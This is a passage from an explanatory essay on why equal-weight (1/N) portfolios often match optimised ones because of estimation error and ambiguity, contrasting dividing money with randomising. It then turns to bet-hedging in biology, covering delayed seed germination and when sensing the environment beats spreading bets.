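The models lost because of estimation error. In *1/N*, the 2006 draft of the article, the best split across US sectors chosen with hindsight had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38, compared with 0.19 for an equal split. When the best split was estimated from past data, the ratio was 0.08.

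Small errors in estimated returns can have very large effects on a portfolio. Suppose two assets both return 8% a year on average, are equally volatile, and have a correlation of 0.99. The best division is half and half. But if the investor estimates the first asset's average return as 9%, Markowitz's formula gives a portfolio with 635% of the money in that asset and a 535% bet against the other.

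DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data an investor would need. If only the average returns are unknown, Markowitz's method does better than equal shares on average once the number of months exceeds

*N* / (S\*² − S²),

where S\* is the Sharpe ratio of the truly best portfolio and S is that of equal shares. With values typical of the US stock market, 0.15 and 0.12, this is about 3,090 months for 25 assets and 6,170 for 50. The full calculation, which allows for errors in the covariances too, gives more than 3,000 and more than 6,000 months. The first figure is over 250 years.

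These numbers hold only if equal shares do nearly as well as the best portfolio. If the best portfolio has a Sharpe ratio of 0.40 and equal shares have one of 0.20, a little over 200 months of data are enough for 25 assets. DeMiguel and colleagues proposed equal shares as a benchmark for more sophisticated strategies and did not recommend the rule as an investment strategy.

### Later tests

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the test on six of the data sets, updated to 2023. Again, no model consistently beat equal shares, but the number of cases in which a model had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than equal shares rose from 5 to 19. They attribute the rise to more volatile markets.

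The 19 wins came from 72 comparisons at a 10% significance level, so chance alone would produce about seven. Twelve of the 19 came from two data sets that share the same 20 portfolios of US stocks. The models did even better when they used all the earlier data instead of only the last ten years, as one would expect if estimation error is the problem.

A model may also beat equal shares only because the few data sets in a test happen to suit it. To guard against this, Li's *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N* compares equal shares with 13 rules that researchers have claimed do better, using many data sets as well as one standard set.

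Equal shares may also do well because they are close to the best portfolio. Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, prove that this is true when there are many assets, a single common factor drives their returns, and the remaining risks average out. Holding a little of everything then amounts to holding the factor. If equal shares achieve 85% of the best Sharpe ratio, Yuan and Zhou's formula requires 3,205 months of data for 25 assets, close to the original figure.

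A rule that is hard to beat may be far from the best, though. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) points out that equal shares can beat an estimated optimal portfolio and still be far from the true optimal portfolio.

Yuan and Zhou also found that investors can beat equal shares by blending them with an estimated portfolio, as long as there are few assets relative to the amount of data. With many assets, adding portfolios based on known market anomalies or machine learning helped substantially, but they warn that this success may not last.

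*Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents select stocks and an optimiser sets their weights. Of 15 optimised portfolios, 11 had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal weighting over six months, and 10 did over 31 months. The AI-screened portfolio also beat an equal-weight portfolio of the same stocks (*p* = 0.062), a comparison that isolates the benefit of optimising the weights. The evidence is modest and covers less than three years.

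Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* that equal weights minimise variance exactly when every row of the covariance matrix has the same total, meaning each item contributes equally to the overall risk. They tested this by combining 13 forecasts of US stock returns. Their method blends equal and optimised weights, and for forecasts one month ahead it produced nearly equal weights. For forecasts one and two years ahead, versions of the optimised weights did best. Combining forecasts differs from dividing money, but optimising the weights involves the same difficulty in estimating covariances.

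Across these studies, equal shares do better than optimised ones mainly because they require less estimation. Spreading money also reduces risk, but optimised portfolios can also be spread.

### Equal shares as a worst-case choice

Worst-case reasoning can lead to equal shares without relying on past performance. Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2011), in *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*, model an investor who doesn't fully trust her best estimate of the distribution of returns. She considers every distribution within distance *κ* of that estimate and chooses the shares whose worst-case risk is lowest.

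The distance measures how far one would have to shift the probabilities, and by how much, to turn one distribution into the other. For many common measures of risk, Pflug and colleagues show that the worst case is

(risk under the best estimate) + *κ* × *C* × ‖*w*‖,

where *C* is a constant that depends on the risk measure and ‖*w*‖ measures how concentrated the shares are. One such measure of concentration is the square root of the sum of the squared shares. It is 1 if all the money is in one asset and 1/√7, or about 0.38, if the investor divides it equally among seven. Concentration is costly because an error of a given size does the most damage when it falls on the largest holdings.

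Equal shares always minimize the second term. When *κ* is small, the first term matters more and the investor relies on her estimate. As *κ* grows, the second term dominates and the best shares become closer to equal.

Pflug and colleagues illustrated this with seven indexes covering stocks, US government bonds, gold and property, using 151 weekly returns from 2007 to 2010. When they measured risk as the average loss in the worst cases, exactly equal shares became optimal at a *κ* of 0.026, well below 0.073, the level at which their general bound guarantees this result. When they measured risk as a combination of the expected loss and its standard deviation, the optimal shares came close to equal but apparently never became exactly so.

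Whether equal shares become optimal depends on how the investor describes her ignorance. In this model she must invest all her money in the listed assets, and errors can affect any of them. If she were extremely cautious and could hold cash with a known return, she would favour cash. Some other measures of the distance between distributions do not guarantee that equal shares become optimal. Pflug and Pohl (2017), in *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization*, add that investors can often estimate each asset's own distribution accurately. An investor who trusts those estimates has less reason to treat all the assets alike.

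Pflug and colleagues do not recommend equal shares in general, but they mention that Markowitz split his own money equally between bonds and equities. He explained that his intention was "to minimize my future regret".

### Dividing money is not randomising

An investor who divides her money equally chooses nothing at random and knows exactly what she holds. For example, she might split it between two independent funds, each equally likely to gain 20% or lose 10%.

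| Choice | Chance of gaining 20% | Chance of gaining 5% | Chance of losing 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One fund** | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **A coin toss between the funds** | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **Half in each fund** | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Picking one fund, dividing the money between funds and tossing a coin to choose a fund all have an expected return of 5%. Dividing the money halves the chance of a loss, while tossing a coin carries the same risk as picking one fund. Data on equal shares are therefore not evidence for randomising. Manski's planner can likewise divide her patients without a lottery.

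The investor described by Pflug and colleagues gains from spreading her money. She arrives at equal shares by optimising in a way that accounts for her distrust of the estimates.

### Bet-hedging

*Optimal germination timing in unpredictable environments* (2020) describes bet-hedging in biology as a strategy that makes reproductive success less variable but lower on average. It can help because populations grow by multiplication, so a single year with no survivors cancels all earlier success.

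Suppose each year favours type A with probability 0.6 and type B otherwise. Individuals that match the year leave three offspring, and the others leave none. A lineage of only type A has the highest average growth, a factor of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 a year, but it dies out in the first year that favours B. Over ten years it has a 99.4% chance of extinction and a 0.6% chance of multiplying by 59,049, which gives an average factor of 357.

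If a share *f* of the lineage is type A, it multiplies by 3*f* in an A year and by 3(1 − *f*) in a B year. In the long run, its yearly growth factor is

(3*f*)^0.6 × (3(1 − *f*))^0.4.

This is highest, at about 1.53, when *f* is 0.6. The average growth factor is then 1.56, less than the all-A lineage's 1.8, but a typical lineage of this kind multiplies by about 70 over ten years.

The Bayesian argument against mixing still holds. For the lineage, each value of *f* is a separate action, and long-run growth is not linear in *f*. A lineage would gain nothing by making one random draw each year for all its members. If it drew A with probability 0.6, it would match the year 52% of the time and die out at the first mismatch.

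The gain therefore comes from spreading the population across types. Randomness is useful because genetically identical seeds have no way to coordinate which of them become type A. If each seed independently becomes type A with the right probability, a large population ends up close to the right proportions. The recommendation system that runs separately on many phones uses randomness for the same purpose.

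### Seeds that wait

Desert annuals, which live for one season, hedge against bad years by keeping some of their seeds dormant in the soil while others sprout. Suppose half of all years are good and turn each sprouting seed into ten, bad years kill every seedling, and 80% of dormant seeds survive each year. If all the seeds sprout, the population dies out in the first bad year. It grows fastest in the long run when about 46% of them sprout each year, which gives a growth factor of about 1.47 a year.

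The ecologist Lawrence Venable and colleagues have studied such plants in the field. *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* (2019) calls delayed germination the classic example of bet-hedging and cites earlier work that demonstrated it in that desert. The best amount of delay also depends on other traits, such as how likely a seed is to die underground.

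One prediction is that plants whose success varies more from year to year should delay germination in more of their seeds. *Ecological, (epi)genetic and physiological aspects of bet-hedging in angiosperms* (2021) describes a pattern consistent with this, with more variable seed production associated with slow, partial germination. More variable seed production is also associated with small seeds, so the comparison can't show that variability alone caused the delay.

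Abley, Goswami and Locke (2024), in *Bet-hedging and variability in plant development*, discuss genetically identical seeds that germinate at different times under the same conditions, a variation that genetic or soil differences would not explain. They show how it could protect *Arabidopsis*, a small plant common in laboratories, against unpredictable lethal stresses. Biologists still know relatively little about how identical seeds come to differ.

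### When sensing is worth its cost

An organism might sense its environment instead of spreading its bets. *Hysteresis Can Grant Fitness in Stochastically Varying Environment* describes a 2005 model in which Edo Kussell and Stanislas Leibler compared organisms that spread their bets by switching type at random with organisms that respond to their surroundings but lose some fitness by doing so.

In the two-type example, a lineage that always sensed the year correctly would triple every year, minus any offspring it gave up in order to sense. Spreading gives it a growth factor of 1.53, so it could give up to 49% of its offspring for perfect sensing without doing worse than by spreading. If type A is favoured 95% of the time, the best spread is 95% type A, which gives a growth factor of 2.46 and lowers that limit to 18%. Sensing adds less when the environment is more predictable. It also adds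 less when the environment rarely changes, because most of the lineage can stay with the type that worked last year.

*Adaptive noise* reports that theoretical studies reached a similar conclusion, finding that random variation works best when information about the environment is poor, is missing or takes too many resources to process.

Organisms can also respond to signals while still spreading their bets. *Evolution of Stress Response in the Face of Unreliable Environmental Signals* distinguishes random switching, which ignores signals, from responding to a signal with a certain probability. In one game-theoretic model, responding probabilistically can outcompete random switching.

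Suppose that each year, before its members take on a type, the lineage sees a lamp that is right 80% of the time. If its members all follow the lamp every year, the lineage dies out the first time the lamp is wrong. If instead 86% of them become type A on red and 27% do on green, it grows by a factor of about 1.84 a year. These shares are the probabilities a Bayesian would give state A after each colour. Using the lamp raises growth from 1.53 to 1.84, and spreading members across both types keeps the lineage alive when the lamp is wrong.

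Field observations alone may not reveal which strategy an organism is using. *Adaptive noise* warns that seemingly random switching may be a tightly controlled response that evolved to match how often each environment occurs.
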